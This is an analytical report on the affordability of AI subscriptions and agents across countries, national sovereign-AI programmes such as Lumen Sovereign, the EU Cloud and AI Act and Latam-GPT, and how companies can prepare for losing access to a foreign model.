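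Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said users had been asking for a more affordable version, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Go Plan in india At ₹399 Per Month*. OpenAI also wanted to win customers in India, a country of 1.4 billion people. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) reported that, starting November 4, 2025, OpenAI gave Indians who signed up a free year of ChatGPT Go. Google and Perplexity also had free offers.

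The first of those free years have now ended, and the subscriptions renew at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). OpenAI is also earning money from these users through advertisements, which it announced in August for Indians on the Free and Go plans, as Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reports.

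### Germany, India and Kenya compared

Annual income per person is roughly $55,000 in Germany, $2,600 in India and $2,100 in Kenya, according to recent World Bank figures, or about $4,583, $217 and $175 a month. The table divides each plan's monthly price by these monthly incomes. It uses US prices, except for Go and Plus in India, which are priced in rupees.

| ChatGPT plan | Germany | India | Kenya |
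|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Plus | 0.4% | 10% | 11% |
| Pro at $100, with GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 46% | 57% |

OpenAI adjusts the price of Go in some other countries too, so Kenyans may pay less than the table assumes. Income per person is an average over everybody, including children, and most people who would consider a Pro plan earn far more. For a software company, a better comparison is between the cost of an AI agent and a programmer's wage.

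An agent works in steps, each time reading what has happened so far and deciding what to do next. ModelCompare's *Claude Fable 5* assumes 12,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens per step. At 10,000 steps a month, or about 450 per working day, an agent would use 120 million input tokens and 6 million output tokens. With Fable 5.2, this would cost $1,200 a month, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

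Most of that input is repeated text. Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that an agent sends the whole conversation again at every step, so the bill grows with the square of the session's length. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a ten-step session sends 55,000 tokens in total and a hundred-step session about 5 million. Providers therefore store repeated text and charge much less to reread it. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. If 90% of the input is stored text, the month costs 108 × $0.20 + 12 × $8 + 6 × $40, or about $358, plus a small storage charge.

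Programmers' pay varies widely within each country, so the next table assumes round figures of $5,500 a month in Germany and $1,000 in both India and Kenya.

| 10,000 agent steps a month | Cost | Share of a German wage | Share of an Indian or Kenyan wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, no stored text | $1,200 | 22% | 120% |
| Fable 5.2, 90% stored text | $358 | 6.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, 90% stored text | $95 | 1.7% | 9.5% |

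With stored text, the German employer recovers the cost of Fable if the agent saves a programmer a day and a half of work each month, while the Kenyan employer needs it to save eight days. A Kenyan company may therefore sensibly choose Sol, or no agent, for work that a German company would give to Fable.

The comparison is less discouraging for companies that sell their work abroad. An outsourcing firm in Bangalore that bills a German client in euros can weigh the agent's cost against that revenue. This may be one reason software makes up 45.2% of Indians' Claude tasks, the highest share Anthropic found in any country.

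### Taxes, exchange rates and payment

Taxes raise these prices somewhat. Kenya charges 16% value added tax on digital services from abroad, which turns a $20 subscription into $23.20, or 13% of the average monthly income. Germany's rate is higher, at 19%, but a subscription takes so small a share of German incomes that the tax makes little difference. Choosing a Chinese provider does not avoid the tax, since Kimi's *Model Pricing* also lists prices without tax, which Kimi adds according to the customer's location.

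The local cost of a subscription priced in dollars also changes with the exchange rate. In January 2023 a dollar cost about 124 Kenyan shillings, and a year later it cost about 160. A $20 subscription therefore rose from about 2,500 to 3,200 shillings without OpenAI raising its price, and became cheaper again when the shilling recovered in 2024. Indians who subscribe in rupees don't face this risk from month to month, but Indian companies that buy tokens do.

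Some people can afford a subscription but have no way to pay for it. Many Indians have no credit card but use UPI, an instant bank payment system that OpenAI began accepting when it launched Go. Several Nigerian banks suspended foreign payments on naira cards around the end of 2022 and restored them only in 2025. For much of that time, Nigerians needed a dollar account or an intermediary to subscribe. There is little evidence on how many people these obstacles keep from subscribing.

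### How far income explains use

Anthropic compares countries' use of Claude by dividing each country's share of worldwide use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a score of 1 means average use. In September 2025, Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use per working-age person was thus about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

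In a later study of a million conversations from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude use per person was 0.7% higher for each 1% of extra income per person. Income per person in Germany is about 21 times India's, so Germans would be expected to use Claude about 8.5 times as much per person as Indians (21^0.7). India ranked second in the world in total use but 101st of 116 countries in use per person, which is about what would be expected from its income. Anthropic found no sign that low-use countries were catching up or falling further behind compared with three months earlier.

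In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, Strauss (2026) reanalysed the same data and objected to using one figure for the whole world. He found that 1% more income went with 0.76% more use among poorer countries, 0.44% among middle-income countries and 0.63% among rich ones. He concluded that middle-income countries such as Brazil and Malaysia use AI more than their wealth predicts. But the lower figure shows only that income differences within the middle group go with smaller differences in use, and the group's overall use could still be high or low. The three figures are also imprecise because each group has only 38 countries. His results still support Anthropic's finding for the poorest countries, a group in which he includes India.

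Even there, income may affect use through something other than price. People in richer countries have better internet connections and more office jobs, and Anthropic mentions ability to pay as only one possible factor. Microsoft's data help a little because they count anyone who uses an AI product, including a free one. According to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North (the richer countries) used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. This gap is far smaller than those in Anthropic's data, which suggests that many people in poorer countries use AI, but less intensively or in free versions. However, the two companies measure different things, so comparing their data can't show how much of the gap in use is due to price.

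Microsoft describes the gap as widening. It grew from 12.1 percentage points in the first quarter to 12.6 in the second, but the northern rate was about 1.8 times the southern one in both quarters. Income also predicts AI use poorly among rich countries. The United States ranked 21st, at 33.0%, while the United Arab Emirates reached 70.1%. Microsoft estimates these rates from data its own products collect, adjusted for each country's devices and internet access (*The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, 2026). The estimates are probably least reliable where most people go online by phone, as in India and Kenya.

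### Does restriction raise prices?

Restricting a model does not always seem to raise its price. GPT-6 Astra, which is on general sale, costs $10 for input and $50 for output. GPT-6 Rosalind, a restricted model for the life sciences, costs the same, but GPT-6 Cyber, which is also restricted, costs twice as much. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference. Cyber may be more expensive to run, or security teams may be willing to pay more.

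Anthropic's prices suggest that restricting access to a model does not generally raise its price. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as the restricted Mythos Preview when it launched in June, according to Apidog. But a later Anthropic rate card lists the same price for the restricted Mythos 5.1 and the generally available Fable 5.1, so the new generation of models was cheaper whether or not Anthropic restricted it. The US order of June 2026 had no visible effect on prices either, since Fable 5.1 cost the same $10 and $50 as Fable 5 had before the ban.

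Competition affects prices. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* that some Indians who try to cancel ChatGPT Go, complain about the price and say they are switching to Google's Gemini are offered three months at ₹99 a month, a 75% discount. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI would have less reason to offer this discount if a government order removed Gemini from the Indian market, though nobody has observed this. But prices briefly fell after OpenAI blocked Chinese developers in 2024, because Chinese companies offered discounts to win the customers it had cut off.

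The effect of compliance costs is also conjecture. Developers don't publish how much they spend on identity checks, reviews of resellers and better safeguards. The cost may be too small to show in the price when spread over billions of tokens. The burden would be heavier for a small reseller in Nairobi that has to document its owners and investigate its customers.

Computing power is scarce enough for OpenAI to charge three times the standard rate for its fastest service, rising to six times in March 2027. Demand alone could explain this, so access rules may not be a factor. Chip controls could raise the price of hosting models in countries that need licences, but they could also lower the price of hosted access everywhere by leaving more chips for American data centres.

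### Cheaper models, expensive frontier

The best evidence that price is not a lasting barrier is how quickly it falls for a given level of ability. An earlier copy of OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 for input and $20 for output. GPT-6 Sol replaced it at half that price on September 22, 75 days after GPT-5.6 went on general sale. Anthropic cut its prices by 20% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, while the score on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, rose from 32.4% to 49.1%. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

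A clinic in Kenya that wants help with appointment letters benefits fully from falling prices, because its task stays the same. A software company that has to keep up with German competitors benefits much less, because the price of the best model on general sale has not fallen in the same way. Finout pointed out at the launch that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous best general model. Even after the November price cut, Fable 5.2 costs 60% more per token than Opus 4.8 did.

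For such a company, a high price works like a delay. In the wage comparison, Fable costs a Kenyan employer 5.5 times as much as a German one, relative to a programmer's pay. If prices fall ninefold a year, the slow end of Epoch's range, Kenyan employers would wait about nine months for today's Fable to cost them the share of pay that it costs German employers now. That is longer than the five months that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited for a Mythos model, even though no government or company has restricted Kenya's access.

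## How third countries plan for losing access

Customers who can afford a foreign model still have to plan for losing access to it. Several governments are funding their own models or computing power. Britain's programme targets frontier AI, as does part of the EU's. Canada's is mainly about computing power and control of data, and a Latin American project concentrates on local language and culture. All of these programmes depend on American-designed chips. A cheaper option for companies is to keep a second model tested and ready.

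| | Public money | Computing power | Model | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumen Sovereign, Britain | Computing time from a £500 million programme | 500,000 GPU-hours | For programming and specialised work | In development, due in late 2026 |
| EU Technological Sovereignty Package | No single total | Aims to triple data centre capacity in five to seven years | EUROPA, a related project, with over 400 billion parameters | Cloud and AI act still a proposal in November 2026 |
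| Canada's compute strategy | C$2 billion | Subsidised data centres and public supercomputers | None of its own; supports Cohere | Further funding plan in November 2025 |
| Latam-GPT | About $550,000 for the first version | Rented from Amazon at first | Meta's Llama, retrained on regional text | First version presented in February 2026 |

### Britain's Lumen Sovereign

In April 2026 the British government awarded Cosine, a London start-up founded in 2022, 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. IT Brief UK's *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (2026) adds that the venture arm of the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme got an option to invest in Cosine's next funding round. Startups Magazine values the computing time at "millions of pounds", but at the cheapest rental prices it would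 be closer to £1 million.

Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) lists thirteen organisations that are helping to design the model, including BAE Systems, BT, HSBC and the Alan Turing Institute. The companies signed memoranda of understanding (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*), which don't normally oblige anyone to buy the product. Vodafone's business division joined in July (Mobile News, *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*). In September the Welsh Government agreed to supply data to improve the model's Welsh (Stubbs, 2026, *Welsh Government partners with AI firm to advance Welsh-language AI*). There was no public sign of a release by early December.

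Lumen's computing budget of 500,000 GPU-hours is very small for a frontier model, which is what Cosine calls it. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, so the whole machine could supply those hours in less than four days. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 7 × 10^23 operations in that time, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 that BIS used in 2025 to define the most advanced models. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours, more than five times Lumen's budget, to train its V3 model in 2024.

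Cosine can manage with so little because it is "upcycling" an existing mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few of many sub-networks process each token. Engineers typically enlarge such a model by copying some of its sub-networks, then continue training it. The larger model keeps most of what the original learned, so Lumen could turn out quite good at programming, which gets about a third of the computing time. Cosine has not named the original design or said who trained its weights.

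Cosine promises banks and defence companies that they can run its Lumen model on their own servers, even without an internet connection, so that no data leaves the building and no foreign government can switch it off. A bank could value that control highly and still use Claude for less sensitive work.

### The EU's cloud and AI package

The European Commission proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package on June 3, nine days before the US order against Anthropic. The package contains measures on chips, AI, cloud computing and open-source software (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026). It includes two proposed laws, a new Chips Act and the Cloud and AI Development Act.

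European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the explanatory text of the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Three companies from outside the EU control over 70%. The act would speed up data centre construction by creating zones where permits take no more than twelve months, and would rate cloud services at four levels of "Union assurance". Public bodies would have to buy at least level 1, which providers can claim after assessing themselves. For activities that matter to public order, they would have to use one of the higher, audited levels.

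A provider controlled from outside the EU could reach level 3 only if the Commission recognised its home country. To be recognised, the country could have no measures that compel a provider to disrupt its service or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States seems unlikely to meet these conditions after June, since the Commerce Department used export law to do both.

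The ratings cover how a provider delivers an AI service, not the model itself. A German company that ran Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers in Frankfurt could therefore earn a high rating with a Chinese model. This loophole is limited, because nobody can withdraw downloaded weights. But a ministry could not use the rating to assess faults in the model or find out who will supply the next version.

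Critics object to the proposal for opposite reasons. Peters (2026), writing for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large American cloud companies, argues in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* that it discriminates against foreign providers. Irion and Warso (2026) conclude in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that it is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence on foreign clouds as an information security problem. The effect depends largely on the member states, which would decide which public activities need the higher levels. If they assign only a few activities to those levels, Irion and Warso are right and the American companies have little to fear.

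The act would do less for frontier models. The Commission could recognise "frontier AI priority projects" in which at least three member states pool computing time, and the EU would match their contribution if it had capacity to spare. The act's financial statement budgets €9.3 million for 2028 to 2034, which covers the non-staff costs of administering the new rules. Money for projects would have to come from research and competitiveness funds. The act also defines frontier AI broadly, to include models that "approach" the state of the art.

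In February 2026 the EU opened a contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, for a model with more than 400 billion parameters. The winner, announced in June, was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn with Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation (Petryszyn, 2026, *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT*). It is to build an open-source model that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject*. Mistral's Large 4, released in October 2026, already has a trillion parameters, more than twice the contest's minimum, though size is only a rough guide to ability.

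Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) covered efforts by members of the European Parliament to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers. The Cloud and AI Development Act was still going through Parliament a week later, when European Parliament Research published *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) on November 18.

### Canada and Latin America

Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, announced in December 2024, is worth up to C$2 billion. It offers C$700 million to help companies build data centres, C$1 billion for public supercomputers, and C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing time. The first large award, of up to C$240 million, went to the Toronto developer Cohere, which planned to get the computing power from a new Ontario data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company. In November 2025 the federal budget set out C$925.6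 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, though the government had already provided for most of that money.

The strategy funds the resources that companies and universities need to build models. Cohere sells models that a bank or ministry can run on its own servers, and doesn't try to match the largest American models. Its Command A, released in 2025, needs only two chips. Such models suit customers who worry about where their data goes, but not those who need the best available model for finding software flaws.

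Latam-GPT is instead meant to address a gap in models trained mostly on English text, which often contain little information about Latin American history, law and ways of speaking. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinates the project with institutions across the region. The team took Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published, and trained it further on regional material. It used Amazon's cloud for the first version and planned to move later work to a university supercomputer in northern Chile, at a cost of nearly $5 million.

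Nobody expected Latam-GPT to rival Claude on that budget. A school in Bolivia might still prefer it for a lesson on local history, and the project has succeeded if it does. But losing access to Claude would hurt a Bolivian software company just as much as it would have without Latam-GPT.

### What "sovereign" leaves in foreign hands

Politicians and companies use "sovereign" for all of this, but a country can control one layer of an AI system without controlling the others.

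| Layer | Lumen Sovereign | EU package and EUROPA | Canada and Cohere | Latam-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | American design | Mostly American design | Mostly American design | Supplied through Amazon at first |
| Data centres | Public, in Bristol | In the EU, some foreign-owned | In Canada, some run by a US company | Amazon's at first |
| Weights | Held in Britain, origin undisclosed | To be published | Cohere's own | Held in the region, derived from Meta's |
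| Staff | Start-up in London | European consortium | Company based in Toronto | Chilean centre and regional partners |
| Updates | Cosine, if it gets more computing time | Depend on further funding | Cohere | Depend on a new open-weight model |

Cosine promises "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure" in its announcement, but Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips. Of the £1.1 billion the British government has planned for AI hardware, £750 million is for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (Blackman, 2026) also reports nearly £4 billion of private commitments from AMD, an American chip designer, and Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam. In November the government invested in Fractile, a British firm designing AI chips, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Fractile will still need a factory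 that can make advanced chips, and Britain doesn't have one.

Foreign suppliers differ in how soon they could cause trouble. Access to a hosted model or a rented data centre can end within hours, while chips and weights that a customer already holds keep working. Britain could run Isambard-AI for years after a US ban on chip sales, but couldn't expand it. Latam-GPT and perhaps Lumen are vulnerable when they need updates, because a team that builds on someone else's published model has to wait for the next one. A project can change suppliers as long as somebody keeps publishing models, as Singapore's SEA-LION did when it switched from American base models to a Chinese one.

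Countries planning for a loss of access can easily overlook the risk of losing staff. Engineers can accept American job offers, and a foreign company can buy a whole start-up. Google has owned DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI laboratory, since 2014. British ministers have been able to block such takeovers on security grounds since 2022, but they can't stop engineers from resigning.

By this test, a customer running Lumen on its own servers would be well protected against a sudden cut-off, even though the chips are American. Customers who run Cohere's models on their own servers have similar protection, while those who use Cohere's hosted service also depend on whoever runs the data centre. The EU act would mainly protect the cloud layer.

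### A few days of Google's spending

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, or about $250 million a day. The table converts other budgets into days of that spending, at rough exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound, $1.15 to the euro and US$0.72 to the Canadian dollar.

| Programme | Budget | Equivalent at Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Latam-GPT, first version | $550,000 | 3 minutes |
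| Britain's Sovereign AI programme | £500 million | 2.6 days |
| European Future AI Lab (initial funding) | €1 billion | 4.6 days |
| Britain's AI hardware plan | £1.1 billion | 5.7 days |
| Canada's compute strategy | C$2 billion | 5.8 days |
| EU "AI gigafactories" (2025 target, public and private) | €20 billion | 92 days |

The gap is somewhat smaller than the comparison suggests, because Alphabet's data centres also serve YouTube, its search engine and its cloud customers, and because a country that only wants a good model can copy published methods for a fraction of their original cost. But most of the public budgets cover several years, which makes the gap wider. Only the gigafactories, for which the Commission proposed around 100,000 advanced chips each, would be large enough for a European developer to train a model comparable to the best ones.

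### How companies prepare

A company that can't build a frontier model can still find out which of its operations would stop without one. The first step is to list every use, recording the model and version, the provider, the country where the model runs and how long the business could manage without it. An insurer might find that its marketing team could wait a month but its claims department only two days, so only the claims department would need an expensive backup.

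The Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, already requires banks and insurers in the EU to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to plan an exit from any that support critical functions. Under the proposed cloud act, companies in other essential sectors could carry out a similar assessment voluntarily.

A company that could lose access to its AI model needs a substitute it has already tested. A prompt written for Claude may give worse results with Mistral's model, and software that expects answers in a particular format may fail altogether. An insurer, for example, could run several hundred old claims through both models every quarter and compare the decisions. It could also routinely send 5% of new claims to the substitute, so that staff notice problems before they have to rely on it. If the substitute is a hosted model, the company should reserve capacity,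 because other customers will be switching on the same day.

| Substitute | Order against one new model | Order against all US hosted models | Provider fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Another American provider | Works | Fails | Works |
| European hosted model | Works | Works | Works |
| Open weights on the company's own servers | Works | Works | Works |

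An older Claude model was enough in June 2026, which is an argument against overpaying for protection against a cut-off. *Sovereign AI is no longer a nice to have* (Liu, 2026) describes companies adding open-source models because of rising costs and worries about control of their data. A company that has already added them for those reasons gets that protection at almost no extra cost.

Contracts can limit the financial loss. Customers can ask for notice before a model is withdrawn, a refund of prepaid fees, release from minimum purchases, and help moving to another supplier. But a contract cannot make an American provider break American law, and many contracts excuse a supplier when a government order prevents delivery. Software buyers sometimes use escrow, where a third party holds the source code and hands it over if the seller fails. A developer of closed models is unlikely to agree to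 this for its weights, which are its most valuable asset, and handing them to a foreign customer might require an export licence.

### When is a substitute worth its cost?

A substitute is worth paying for if the yearly chance of a cut-off, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, exceeds its yearly cost. If *S* is the yearly cost, *L* the loss without a substitute and *R* the loss with one, the break-even probability is:

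p = S / (L − R)

Suppose a Portuguese insurer loses €25,000 for each day it can't process claims with its usual model. If it has a tested substitute, it needs two days to switch and then loses €2,500 a day because the substitute is slower and makes more mistakes. Without one, it needs 60 days to find and install a model as good as the substitute.

If the cut-off is permanent, the unprepared insurer loses €25,000 a day for 60 days, or €1.5 million. The prepared one loses €25,000 a day for 2 days and €2,500 a day for the other 58, or €195,000, so the substitute saves €1,305,000. If access returns after 18 days, as it did in June, the losses are €450,000 and €90,000, and the substitute saves €360,000.

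| Substitute | Yearly cost | Break-even, permanent cut-off | Break-even, 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested hosted model with reserved capacity | €60,000 | 4.6% a year | 17% a year |
| Open weights on the insurer's own servers | €300,000 | 23% a year | 83% a year |

The hosted substitute is worth having if the insurer expects a permanent cut-off more than about once in 22 years. Its own servers make sense only if it expects one about every four years, or has other uses for them. But the same order might also cut off a hosted substitute from a second American company. If that happened in half of all cut-offs, the average saving would halve and the break-even probabilities would double, to 9% and 33%.

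The amounts are invented, and the probability is harder to estimate than any of them. A government has issued this kind of order once, and it left most of Anthropic's models running. The insurer should also count ordinary reasons for losing a model, such as the provider retiring it or going bankrupt. These are probably more common than government orders, and the same substitute works in those cases too.

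### Build, pool or buy

Supporters of building at home argue that a country without its own developers will have no influence over the technology and nobody who really understands it. In October the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British prime minister, warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" (Daws (2026), in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). A few weeks earlier, British technology executives had asked the government for £20 billion, saying the country risked losing resilience and influence (Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*).

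A £20 billion investment would be 40 times the budget of the Sovereign AI programme but equal to only about 104 days of Alphabet's 2025 spending. Spread over five years, it would cost the government £4 billion a year. Suppose losing American models would cost Britain 1% of its annual output, about £30 billion, and a weaker domestic model would prevent half of that loss. By the break-even formula, the yearly chance of a cut-off would have to exceed 27% to justify the investment as insurance alone. Supporters therefore need to show that it would also create a profitable industry, which is difficult when British companies can buy a better American model or download a comparable one for free.

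Middle powers could share the cost of developing frontier AI. European countries have agreed to set up the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture to work on frontier models. It is due to start in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. If the lab spent €1 billion entirely on renting chips at $3 an hour, it would get about 380 million GPU-hours, some 770 times Cosine's allocation. H100s running at 40% of peak speed would perform more than 5 × 10^26 operations in that time. That is enough for a serious training run by 2025 standards, but developers also need money for salaries, data and many failed experiments, and they soon have to train a new model.

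Joint projects tend to be slow because every government wants some of the jobs and a say in the decisions. Airbus, the usual model for European cooperation, was founded in 1970 and first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. A frontier model stays competitive for less than a year, compared with decades for an airliner. The partners would also have to agree in advance who gets access in a crisis. Otherwise a Portuguese ministry might depend on Paris or Berlin much as it now depends on Washington, though Portugal would at least have a vote in Brussels. The three-country minimum in the Commission's proposal is a sensible compromise because it lets a small group begin without waiting for the other 24.

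The case for continuing to buy from abroad is that foreign models are better and their prices keep falling. A country that saves C$2 billion on computing power can spend it training nurses and civil servants to use AI, which may bring larger gains than owning a model. Governments can also negotiate for access, and competition among American, Chinese and European suppliers gives customers some protection.

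Buying AI from abroad works only while suppliers are willing to sell. If sales stopped, a country that had bought everything from abroad might have no engineers able to install a substitute and no servers to run it on, and it would be looking for both at the same time as everyone else. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* uses the shutdown of Fable 5 as its example of this risk and notes that the British public sector still relies heavily on American-owned technology.

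A country can meet that objection without training a frontier model. It can pay for a few secure data centres, download the best open weights as they appear, and employ people to test and adapt them. If a model of Kimi K3's size needs two eight-chip servers, as estimated earlier, even a small ministry could afford a basic version of this setup, and a public supercomputer like Isambard-AI could serve many ministries in an emergency. But the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that Isambard-AI already supports about 1,000 projects and that demand has exceeded its operators' expectations. The government would therefore have to decide beforehand whose work to interrupt.
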